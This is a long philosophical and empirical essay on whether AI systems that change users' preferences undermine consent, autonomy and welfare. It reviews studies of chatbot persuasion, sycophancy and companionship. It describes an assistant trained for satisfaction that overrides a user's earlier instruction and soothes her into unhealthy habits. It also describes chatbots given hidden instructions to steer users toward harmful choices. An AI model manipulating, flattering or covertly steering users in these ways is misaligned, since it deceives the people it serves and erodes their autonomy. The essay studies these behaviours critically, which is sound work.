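# Whether AI systems that can change people's preferences undermine the ethics of autonomy and consent

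## What consent, autonomy and welfare take for granted about preferences

Much of ethics justifies how we treat people by appeal to what they want. A surgeon may operate because the patient agreed. Adults may live in ways their neighbours think foolish because their lives are their own. On many views, a policy benefits people to the extent that it gets them what they prefer. AI systems such as recommender feeds, chatbots and personal assistants complicate these justifications because they can change what their users want as well as respond to it. These changes can last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which shifts in people's moral judgements persisted for 14 days. Philosophers now ask whether a person's agreement or satisfaction can justify a system's conduct when the system helped to produce that agreement or satisfaction.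 Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want, ask the same question.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She tells her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. Should the assistant follow her earlier instructions or her later ones?

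So far the assistant has done nothing to Alice. She changed her mind, or her resolve weakened, as happens to people on diets. Carroll and colleagues then add a training history. Suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and during training, soothing her health worries satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. The assistant then best meets its objective by setting aside her original instruction, calming her down and supporting a routine of unhealthy meals. Alice ends up truly satisfied, eats without guilt and endorses what the assistant did. But the Alice who gave the first instruction might find the outcome horrifying and call the influence manipulation.

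The variant is more troubling because the assistant passes every obvious check. Alice asks for the food, enjoys it, and approves of how she came to want it. This can happen without anyone wishing her harm.

### What it takes for a preference to change

A preference ranks one option or outcome above another. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), call it a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, unlike the bare claim that salad is better than chips. It differs from a belief about the facts because it is an evaluation, and from a desire because it compares two things, whereas a desire is directed at one. Strict preference is asymmetric, which means that if a person strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y), then it is false that they strictly prefer Y to X (Y ≻ X). Alice can desire both a burger and a salad,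 but she cannot, all things considered, rank each above the other at the same time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) puts both craving gin and wanting to know what happened to an old friend under the heading of desire, but leaves open whether they are the same state of mind. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account that identifies desire by what it does, which is to combine with belief to produce action. On that account, a person who starts acting differently may have new desires or only new beliefs.

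A value is a lasting, general preference, such as a concern for one's health that shows up in many different decisions. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) sort wants into layers, from momentary urges through practical goals and commitments about who one is, up to values, and they stress that the layers can conflict. Alice's first instruction also expresses a higher-order preference, which is a preference about one's own preferences. The standard example is a smoker who would rather not want cigarettes. Alice foresees a craving and doesn't want it to decide what she eats.

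Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add preferences about how one's preferences come about. Someone may be willing to stop worrying about food and still object to a machine talking her out of the worry. Franklin and colleagues also caution that a weak higher-order preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one, so Alice's foresight does not settle the matter just because it involves a higher-order preference.

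A person's ranking of options can change because her beliefs do. In Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff's example, someone who thinks fluoride prevents cavities prefers toothpaste that contains it, and may lose that preference if she stops believing this. She still wants healthy teeth, so her preferences have not changed in the strict sense, which requires a change in what she wants for its own sake. The distinction affects what one should object to. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with language models can disempower users, has a category for users who take on values foreign to them. Its criteria exclude users whose moral views shift because the AI corrected a factual mistake, and users whom the AI helps to articulate values they already held.

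The line is somewhat blurry, since information can change a person without giving her a reason to change. A frightening diagnosis may leave someone indifferent to a career she used to love, even though she has learned nothing new about the career.

Alice's case is ambiguous on this point because "soothing" could mean two things. The assistant may have persuaded her, falsely, that fast food won't harm her, in which case it has deceived her and the ordinary ethics of information applies. Or she may know the risks as well as she ever did but no longer mind them. The second reading is harder to deal with because there is no false belief to correct.

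Behaviour can change while beliefs and preferences stay the same. If the assistant stopped listing salads, Alice would order more burgers. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which prize they win in a lottery. This is a problem for the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preferences by choices. Behaviour can also shape preferences, and Franklin and colleagues point out that it often does. For example, a month of eating burgers might give Alice a taste for them.

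Engineers constantly have trouble isolating what people want for its own sake, because their methods infer preferences from what people click, choose or rate. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that such methods do not separate preferences from mistaken beliefs, temporary appetites and bias. For example, a user who has just eaten breakfast can look like one who no longer likes it. Carroll and colleagues therefore model a changing "cognitive state", which is a broader notion than preference.

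One objection is that AI systems may not change people's underlying preferences at all. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in prices, income and information can explain addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing without any change in underlying tastes, and economists largely stopped discussing preference change as a result. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff doubt that models based on belief alone can explain so much. They also appeal to introspection. Adults lose the favourite pleasures of childhood, and it would be strange to insist that only their beliefs about those pleasures had changed. Their case seems stronger. But even if Stigler and Becker were right, an assistant could still steer what Alice asks for and approves of by steering what she believes, so the worry about justification would remain, as a worry about who controls her information.

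### The job preferences do in each idea

Consent, in the sense that matters for Alice, gives permission. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes it as releasing people from duties. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, holds that valid consent matters mainly because it changes the moral relationship between two people, by cancelling a duty owed to the person who consents. For example, a patient's consent makes an incision surgery rather than assault.

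Consenting is different from wanting, since a patient can dread an operation and still consent to it. Preferences matter before consent is given, because the power to consent lets a person decide, by her own priorities, which of her claims other people must observe. The patient wants to walk again more than she wants to avoid the operation, so she waives her claim against being operated on.

The power has conditions, and Dougherty frames the debate as being about how far the person must be informed, free and competent. Unless we read a great deal into "free", these conditions concern what she knows when she decides, whether anyone is forcing her, and whether she can think the matter through. They don't cover where her priorities came from, so Alice's second request can meet all of them. Her first instruction gave her something like a claim against the company that runs the assistant (whether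 the software itself can owe anyone anything is a separate question), and her later request looks like a competent adult waiving that claim under no threat.

Autonomy means governing one's life by preferences and reasons that are one's own. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides it into agency and authenticity. Agency is the ability to act on one's beliefs and values, with meaningful options to choose from. Authenticity requires that those beliefs and values be one's own in some relevant sense, and not the product of manipulative or distorting influence.

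The two versions of Alice's story fall on different sides of that division. The assistant that refuses to order the burger restricts her agency, though at her own earlier request. The soothing assistant does not restrict it, because every option stays open and the assistant will even place the order. If the soothing assistant wrongs her as an autonomous person, the wrong must concern the authenticity of her preferences. Philosophers disagree about how to tell which preferences are a person's own, but the idea of autonomy means little unless some preferences are a person's own and others are not.

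Welfare, or well-being, is what is ultimately good for a person, rather than useful for getting something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division of theories of welfare into three families.

- Hedonist theories hold that a life goes well for someone to the extent that it is pleasant or happy.
- Desire theories hold that it goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants.
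- Objective list theories hold that certain things, perhaps friendship or knowledge, are good for her whether or not she wants them.

Only desire theories define welfare in terms of preferences. Hedonists and objective list theorists still use preferences as evidence, because observing people's choices is an easy and often reliable way to learn what pleases them or does them good. On a hedonist view, the soothed Alice may be doing well, at least until her health fails. On an objective list view, she is doing badly if health is on the list. A desire theorist has to ask which of her desires count.

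### Who sets the preference

None of this requires preferences to stay the same. People who have children come to care about things that did not interest them before. Schools aim to make pupils value things they did not value when they arrived. A woman who emigrates for the wages may find after ten years that she no longer wants to go home.

Kanwal and Tran collect extensive evidence that people's preferences change. Adolescents give more weight to novelty and peer approval, and older people to close relationships. Hunger changes what people find appealing. Choosing an option often makes people value it more, especially if they had no firm view beforehand. Much of the influence on preferences is deliberate and widely approved, as when schools teach tolerance and self-control or public health campaigns discourage smoking. Some users seek out such influence. Carroll and colleagues observe that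 beneficial influence may be the main thing a tutoring system or therapy chatbot has to offer.

Consent allows for changing preferences because a person gives it at a particular time and can usually withdraw it. Autonomy allows for them because revising one's aims for one's own reasons is a way of exercising it. Change is harder for desire theories of welfare to handle, but they also assume that it happens. Derek Parfit's definition, as reproduced in *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, concerns what would best fulfil someone's desires "throughout his life". Conflicts between earlier and later desires are an old puzzle, and the first version of Alice's story, in which the assistant has not influenced her, is an example.

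Kanwal and Tran complain that alignment research treats preferences as "stable, well-defined, and external to the system". Ethics can do without stability and, with more difficulty, without sharp definition, but it is much harder to see how it could do without the assumption that preferences are external. When a patient agrees to surgery because she wants to walk again, her agreement counts for something partly because the surgeon did not give her that want. Since it comes from outside the transaction, she can use it to judge what the surgeon proposes. Ordinary discussions of consent rarely mention this, presumably because surgeons have no means of creating a desire for surgery in their patients.

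The assumption has never held perfectly. Parents, preachers, advertisers and lovers all shape the wants they later appeal to, and a parent who says "you'll thank me one day" is relying on a judgement that the upbringing will form. This influence probably did limited damage to the practice of consent because it was slow and unreliable, and because other people had opposing influences. An assistant that talks to someone every day, and that its developer trained on that person's reactions, may differ from an advertiser only in degree, but that difference could be enough to undermine consent. If the party asking for permission can reliably make someone want to grant it, the need for permission no longer limits what that party can do.

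People disagree about how much damage that would do, and the charge has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is that AI influence makes some consent invalid, much as fraud and threats do. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), on the ethics of social robots, argues that users whom a robot has funnelled toward a decision have not consented, however well informed they are, if the decision "was not truly theirs to begin with". The theory of consent survives this charge, but it needs a further condition about the origin of the decision, and an account of when a person meets that condition.

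*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap". A person exercises her autonomy by agreeing to an AI system, which may later narrow her choices in areas far from the one she had in mind, in ways she could not have understood when she agreed. Her consent then helps to erode the self-determination that consent is supposed to protect.

In its extreme form, this argument becomes the stronger thesis that AI leaves consent, autonomy and welfare with no basis at all. A system able to produce whatever preference it needs could get a user to agree to almost any conduct, be satisfied with it and endorse the whole process, so none of these responses would count in the conduct's favour. On the weaker view, there is still a fact about which of Alice's wants are her own, however hard it is to establish, and the company that runs her assistant has to respect those wants, whereas on the stronger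 view she may have none left for the company to appeal to.

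## How AI systems change what people want, and what has been measured

The case for the stronger thesis depends partly on what AI systems can do to people. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It was written by researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two outside colleagues. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations and rated each one for three risks. An AI may distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming her suspicion that her neighbours are spying on her. It may distort her value judgements, for example if she asks it whether her partner is a bad person and treats its answer as final. Or it may distort her actions, for example if it writes a message to her ex-boyfriend and she sends it word for word.

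Severe cases were rare. The risk to beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, an online summary of the study, puts the rate of severe risk at about one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. At least one of the three risks was moderate or severe in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development.

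These figures measure only the potential for influence. The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They found no signs of distorted value judgements in that week's sample, but they warn against reading much into this because a transcript seldom shows what a person valued beforehand. They mostly counted a judgement or action as distorted only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed regret, as some did about messages Claude had drafted ("it wasn't me"). Someone whose values had changed thoroughly would not regret the result, so the method would miss the cases that matter most to the stronger thesis.

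User ratings were also a poor warning sign. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell well below average only where there were signs of an inauthentic judgement or action, and regret was often what counted as a sign. Risky conversations became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The cause may be newer models, a change in who leaves ratings, or a change in how much people confide, and the researchers don't claim to know which.

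Experiments can show, at least on average, what would have happened without the AI, which transcripts cannot. The results differ a good deal depending on whether the system chooses what people see, argues with them, flatters them, keeps them company or decides for them.

### Choosing what people see

A recommender feed may change people's tastes without presenting any argument. It puts a few posts, videos or products at the top, and people mostly choose from those. Choosing something often makes people value it more, so their tastes may drift towards what the feed offered. A chatbot makes similar selections when it picks sources to cite or suggests a topic.

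Click records cannot establish that a feed has changed what people want, because they can look the same whether the feed created a taste, revealed an existing one or only narrowed the choice. To tell these apart, an experimenter could randomly assign people to different feeds, offer everyone the same free choice outside the feed, and repeat the offer some weeks after the experiment ended. Without such results, the case that feeds change tastes depends heavily on how plausible the mechanism is.

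*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives some idea of how easily a platform can steer attention. In this field experiment, the researchers built their own chatbot service and paid 3,160 American voters to use it as an everyday assistant. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to bring up universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it fit naturally into a conversation. After five weeks, only a third of that group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Over the remaining three weeks, the share rose to 60%. These two small changes seem to have altered what people chose to talk about, but everyone received them, so there was no comparison group. The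 change in exposure and behaviour had little visible effect on what people thought of basic income.

### Persuasion in conversation

The chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each participant's initial view of basic income, at most once in a relevant conversation. After eight weeks, participants' attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. In a yes-or-no vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the shift would be about one percentage point. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

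Part of the gap arose because four in ten people in the first group never saw the message. But even among those who did, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark probably influences people much less than a sustained argument. Participants were also more likely than the comparison group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company can apparently achieve little in secret by merely changing its chatbot's instructions, at least on one issue in eight weeks. Velez and colleagues concede that a model trained to persuade, or one that drew on biased sources, might achieve more.

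Open persuasion has large effects, but they fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports British experiments in which 36% to 42% of the immediate effect on political attitudes remained after a month. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that about 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained at follow-up. It also compared the AI with professional charity canvassers, and neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

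*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on people's political behaviour as well as their stated attitudes.

Most of these experiments measured attitudes to policies, which can change without a change in what people value. Someone who hears that a basic income would reduce poverty may come to support it while caring about poverty no more than before. Velez and colleagues cite earlier findings that the most persuasive conversations are long and dense with information. This would be expected if the conversations worked mainly by changing beliefs.

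In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first was meant to help the user. The second had the hidden aim of steering the user towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a list of manipulation techniques from the psychological literature. Participants imagined being a user choosing, for example, a fitness tracker within a budget or a way to handle a conflict with a close friend. They rated four options, talked with the assistant for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

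In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with the manipulative assistants and 28% with the helpful one (36% in the paper's abstract). In the emotional scenarios, the figures were about 42% and 13%. The list of techniques added little to the rate of harmful choices. Between 76% and 87% of participants found the manipulative assistants helpful, so people can approve of a system that steers them towards harm, whether or not it has changed what they want.

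Sabour and colleagues describe the results as shifts in preference, and the ratings do compare options. But the financial scenarios fixed the user's needs and budget in advance, so a participant who switched to a tracker with costly subscription fees had probably come to believe, wrongly, that it met those needs better. The emotional scenarios are less clear-cut, because someone who decides to avoid a quarrel may have come to care less about settling it. The experiment did not test whether any of the shifts lasted, which would have been hard because the researchers told everyone the truth at the end.

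### Flattery

Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with users and approve of them more than the facts warrant. Many researchers fear that this pushes people further in the direction they were already leaning.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people talked to one of two versions of GPT-4o, one that treated the user's actions as justified and one that treated them as unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version were less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that comparing a flattering AI with one instructed to disapprove cannot show how the flattering AI affects people who would otherwise have consulted no AI.

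Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment that included people who decided without a chatbot. About 1,500 participants each faced ten of thirty decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to share with another person. They first said which way they were leaning. The chatbot flattered them by offering 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have been without it. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse. A chatbot instructed to flatter more reduced this convergence, but did not drive people further apart than having no chatbot.

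Conlon and Schwardmann think users discount the flattery they have come to expect and take in the information that comes with it. People became more accurate on questions with right answers, which fits this explanation. The experiment measured choices straight after each conversation, so it is good evidence against the simplest fear about flattery but provides little evidence about what months of flattery might do.

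Repeated flattery from a chatbot may affect where people turn for advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some had no chatbot, and the rest discussed personal matters every other day with one that was flattering, neutral or challenging. Participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to the chatbot and to friends and family. The preference for friends and family was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, in the flattered group than in the neutral group. The flattered group was also slightly less satisfied with its social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven), although it spent about as much time with other people.

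This trial did measure a preference, since it compared two sources of advice. The shift was associated with feeling understood by the chatbot, but not with feeling more certain. It appeared early and lasted the full three weeks, but people were still using the chatbot throughout.

The two teams' findings also seem to conflict on whether people want to be flattered. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps people want information when deciding how to invest and sympathy when talking about their families. Ordinary chatbots may also already flatter about as much as people like.

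### Companionship and attachment

Some chatbots joke, share confidences and express feelings, as a friend would. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of this behaviour by adjusting a model's internal activations by different amounts. For a month, 2,028 British adults talked for five to ten minutes each weekday to a version somewhere between very warm and very cold. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

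At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. Over the same weeks, they reported more sadness when their conversations ended, and the increase was steeper with the warm versions. Much of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. By the end of the month, those who had used warm versions were 5.83 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used cold ones, but their emotional and social health was no better.

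This result comes closer to a change in wanting itself than anything in the persuasion experiments. Participants found the warm versions less engaging than at first and no more helpful, whereas we would expect their ratings to rise if they had merely learned that the chatbot was pleasant or useful. Psychologists know this separation of wanting from liking from research on addiction. About 23% of individual participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that warm versions produced one additional case for every 23 people who used them instead of cold ones.

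Repetition seems to matter, since a single conversation had no detectable effect on the desire for AI companionship a month later. How long the effect of a month of conversations lasts is unknown, because the researchers took their final measurements at the end of the month.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a 28-day trial they ran with OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who said they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The researchers assigned conversation topics at random. Preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people who discussed personal topics and fell slightly among those who discussed impersonal ones. The results are weakened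 by the loss of more than half of those who enrolled from the final sample, and by the reliance on reported preferences, with no record of whom people actually turned to.

Changed beliefs probably account for much of this. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for the future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. People also thought more highly of the AI's emotional support afterwards, including those who had wanted a human. Someone who expects a cold machine and gets a sympathetic reply has learned something, but her wish for sympathy may not have changed. Still, if she then confides in her friends less often, she could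 eventually care less about confiding in them.

### Handing over one's own judgement

A person can also ask the system to decide for her. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) call this using a language model as an oracle. "What should my fitness goals be?" is an oracle question, whereas asking for ways to identify one's goals is not. The danger is that she adopts the model's answer without ever working out what she wants. Traditional oracles, such as a coin toss, could have the opposite effect. People's reactions to the result tend to reflect what they already preferred, which helps them notice that preference. A confident answer tailored to her situation may make her less likely to notice her own.

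Cheng and colleagues classified about 68,000 prompts from two public collections. Most were not personal questions. People asked for a verdict in over 90% of their questions about somebody's motives or about right and wrong, compared with slightly under half of their questions about what to do.

The researchers also obtained 140,834 messages from the chat histories of 52 volunteers, going back to December 2022. For a given volunteer, the odds that a personal question took the oracle form rose by about 40% a year. But oracle questions did not grow as a share of all messages, partly because requests for ghost-written personal messages declined. Only 12 of the 52 volunteers correctly named their most frequent kind of personal use. After seeing the analysis, 19 said they meant to rely on the AI less. One volunteer asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?"

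A chatbot's behaviour has some effect on how often people defer to it. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues and found that oracle questions made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. In another experiment, 520 people discussed a decision with an AI that the researchers described as either an AI or a human. Oracle questions made up 20.0% of messages when people were told their partner was an AI and 11.1% when they were told it was a human. The AI also behaved differently in the two conditions, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

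All of this measures requests for judgement, not what people did with the answers or whether they came to want different things. Deference is also not always a loss, since someone may know exactly what she values and still prefer to let a better-informed adviser choose the means. One way to detect a harmful change would be to have people make some decisions without the model, at intervals over a year or so. It would be a bad sign if their answers became less firm or moved towards what the model usually recommends, and a worse one if they could no longer say what they wanted until they had asked it.

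### Telling a new want from a new belief

Suppose people who have used an assistant for a month now rank fast food above salad. To conclude that the assistant changed what they want for its own sake, we would need to know how their rankings would have developed without it. Random assignment lets researchers estimate this on average for a group, but not for any one person, because nobody can observe how someone who used the assistant would have ranked the foods without it.

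Researchers would also need to rule out a change of belief. They could ask people what they think fast food does to them, correct any mistakes, and see whether the new ranking persisted. Sabour and colleagues came close to such a test when they told participants the truth, but they did not then ask for a third set of ratings, which would have shown how much of the shift depended on false beliefs. Finally, researchers would need to check again long after people had stopped using the assistant, preferably by observing what they do, because Cheng and colleagues' volunteers described their own habits so badly.

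None of these experiments shows a deep and lasting change in what people want that a change in belief couldn't explain. The persuasion studies follow people for a month or more, but they mostly measure changes in attitude that a change in belief could explain. Kirk and colleagues come closest to isolating a change in wanting, but they don't measure whether it lasts after the conversations end. The experiment on moral values, in which shifts persisted for 14 days, is perhaps the best evidence of a change that is both deep and lasting. But people can revise a moral judgement because they have heard a new argument or fact, and two weeks is short compared with how long people usually hold their values.

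Researchers have found very little direct evidence that AI systems have caused lasting changes in what people want for its own sake. They have better evidence of modest shifts over a few weeks in whom people want to talk to and how much they want an AI's company. These results don't rule out larger changes, because the longest trial lasted about two months and many people have now been using chatbots for years.

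## The argument that preferences an AI can change cannot justify what it does

Researchers have measured mostly modest effects so far, but the philosophical argument concerns what would follow if a system could make people approve of almost anything it did. The argument has four steps.

1. Only what a person wants, accepts or would endorse can justify what others do to that person.
2. A standard justifies an act only if the agent did not set the standard in order to pass.
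3. A system that can change preferences can bring about approval for a wide range of acts.
4. So the approval of its users cannot justify what such a system does.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which seems plausible. If a student can write the answer key after taking an exam, the student's full marks are no reason to offer them a place at medical school.

Step 1 is too strong. In *On the abolition of man*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) imagines shooting a dart at a Nazi who is about to kill five children. The drug in the dart would make the man permanently kind, a change he would reject even on reflection. Carlsmith thinks firing the dart is permissible, and the justification is the children's lives, not anything the man wants. Step 1 is more plausible when an AI's conduct mainly affects the person it is acting for, such as when an assistant orders her dinner. Even then, someone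 who believes that health is good for people whether or not they want it has another basis for judging the assistant.

The words "in order to pass" are also a problem because they suggest a plan, and nobody in Alice's story plans to manufacture her approval. The assistant soothes her as a by-product of being trained for satisfaction. If step 2 required a plan, a company could escape it by not looking closely at how its product gets good ratings. It seems better to ask whether the system behaves as it does because that behaviour produces approval. By that test, the soothing assistant falls under step 2 whether or not software has intentions.

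Finally, the reasoning has a gap between step 2, which is about standards an agent has set, and step 3, which is about what a system can do. The conclusion follows for approval the system produced, but not yet for approval it could have produced and didn't.

### Three conclusions

Suppose the argument succeeds against the soothing assistant. It is then easy to slide from a modest conclusion to a drastic one.

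- Alice's consent to the fast food is void, so it gives the company no permission.
- Nobody can tell what Alice really wants, because anything she says or does may be the assistant's work.
- The ideas of consent, autonomy and welfare lose their hold. "What Alice really wants" no longer refers to anything, so there is no point in asking whether the assistant respects it.

Consent can be void even when everyone knows what the person wants. If an engineer finds a log showing that the assistant tried forty ways of calming Alice and kept the one after which she ordered the most, her consent may well be void. But the engineer can still see from the log what she wanted before and what changed it.

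Someone's approval can lose some of its value as evidence of what they want without losing all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the assistant's suggestions are good by the standards Alice held when she installed it, and that without its influence she approves of 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. When she approves of a suggestion, the probability that it is good is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 82%. If the assistant learns to win her approval for 40% of the bad suggestions, that probability drops to about 69%. If it can win her approval for 95% of good and bad suggestions alike, her approval is no longer evidence, because the probability is 50%, the same as before she answered.

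The calculation needs a fixed standard for what makes a suggestion good, which here is the standard Alice started with. To conclude that the ideas of autonomy and consent are themselves undermined, one would have to show that no such standard exists, and none of the four steps does.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Political philosophers worried about states that produce their own support long before chatbots existed. Bernard Williams held that a state rules legitimately, and not by force alone, only if it can offer its subjects a justification they can accept. His Critical Theory Principle adds that people's acceptance does not count if the coercive power being justified produced it. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2021) gives the example of a state that brainwashes people through the media it owns. The state's justification is circular because it uses its power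 to make people accept that power. Williams also remarked, in a passage reproduced in *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2015), that people can be "drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise", so a lack of complaints proves little. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes Williams's remedy as asking whether people would still accept their rulers' authority if they were not subject to force.

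Aytac thinks the principle excludes too much. Some people accept a state because the power it exercises over others is part of their social identity. The state's power produced their acceptance, but the state did not coerce or dominate them. Aytac would therefore restrict the principle to cases of domination.

The dispute matters for AI because chatbot companies do not usually coerce their users. If manufactured acceptance is wrong because of the coercion behind it, Williams's principle barely applies to them. If the fault is circularity, as Aytac takes Williams's version to imply, then a company that cites approval its own product created commits the same fault without threatening anyone. But circularity only shows that the approval is a bad reason. To show that the company wronged Alice, we must also show that it needed her permission or that the way it changed her was wrong in itself.

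*The Dependence Effect* (Galbraith, 1958) applied similar reasoning to economics. Galbraith argued that economists could not defend ever-higher production on the grounds that it satisfied people's wants if production created those wants, whether through advertising or because people want what their neighbours have. He compared supporters of this defence to a humanitarian who begs for more hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full.

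Galbraith thought a want could be worth satisfying even if its origin was strange. If demons filled a man each morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, there would be every reason to help him get these goods. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might do better with fewer demons than with more goods. Galbraith also claimed that wants which advertising can create are not very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

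Hayek (1961) argued against that further claim in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*. He wrote that people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want everything else from those around them. Nobody would have a taste for Jane Austen's novels if she had not written them, and schools deliberately instil a taste for literature, but he argued that this does not make literature unimportant.

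Hayek was right that a learned want can be important, but his point does not answer the hospital example. The patients' injuries are real and they urgently need treatment, yet the doctor cannot defend his conduct by pointing out how many people he treats.

Hayek also replied on factual grounds that producers try to shape what people want, but no producer can determine it, because competitors and other consumers influence people too. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine consumers' wants. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether a company could now do this. *F.A. Hayek on the political economy of endogenous preferences* (Dold and Lewis, 2022) documents several places in Hayek's work where changing preferences play a significant part, even though he also wrote that economists should take preferences as given.

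In 2023 Malte Dold applied the problem to contractarian economics, which justifies markets and political institutions by the voluntary agreement of the people who live under them. Viktor Vanberg, a leading defender of this approach, argues that people can only choose by their present preferences, and that it doesn't matter if those preferences change as long as choices are voluntary and informed. Dold doubts that information is enough. He cites an experiment in which terminally ill patients chose between comfort care and treatment to prolong their lives. When comfort care was already ticked on the form, 77% of patients chose it, compared with 66% when nothing was ticked and 43% when life extension was ticked. The researchers then explained what they had done and let everyone choose again, and two of the 132 patients changed their minds.

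Learning about the ticked box's influence did not undo it. The box may have given patients a preference, or they may have seen little difference between the options and not wanted to reopen a painful subject.

Another economist in this tradition, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, accepts that people constantly shape one another's preferences. He thinks the resulting preferences still deserve respect as long as the influences compete and nobody has an "influence monopoly". Dold considers this incomplete because people with too many options may fall back on defaults, so they also need the ability to reflect on what they prefer.

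C. S. Lewis came closest to the drastic conclusion that the ideas themselves lose their authority. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he imagined "Conditioners" who use eugenics, education and propaganda to give all later generations whatever values they choose. Earlier teachers had passed on a moral order that they believed also bound them. The Conditioners decide what conscience will contain, so they cannot consult conscience about that decision. Lewis wrote that "Duty itself is up for trial" and "cannot also be the judge". He thought the Conditioners would lose their standards too, and expected them to act on whatever impulses they happened to have.

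Lewis concluded that we can distinguish rule from tyranny only if we believe in objective value, which he called the Tao. Carlsmith objects that if the absence of objective value would have terrible consequences, that gives us a reason to hope it exists, but no evidence that it does.

### Parents and teachers

If approval cannot justify an act when the person who benefits from that approval helped to form it, parents seem unable to justify how they raise their children by appealing to the children's approval. Carlsmith argues that Lewis's reasoning, without the Tao, would imply that ordinary parents and teachers are tyrants, just as the Conditioners are.

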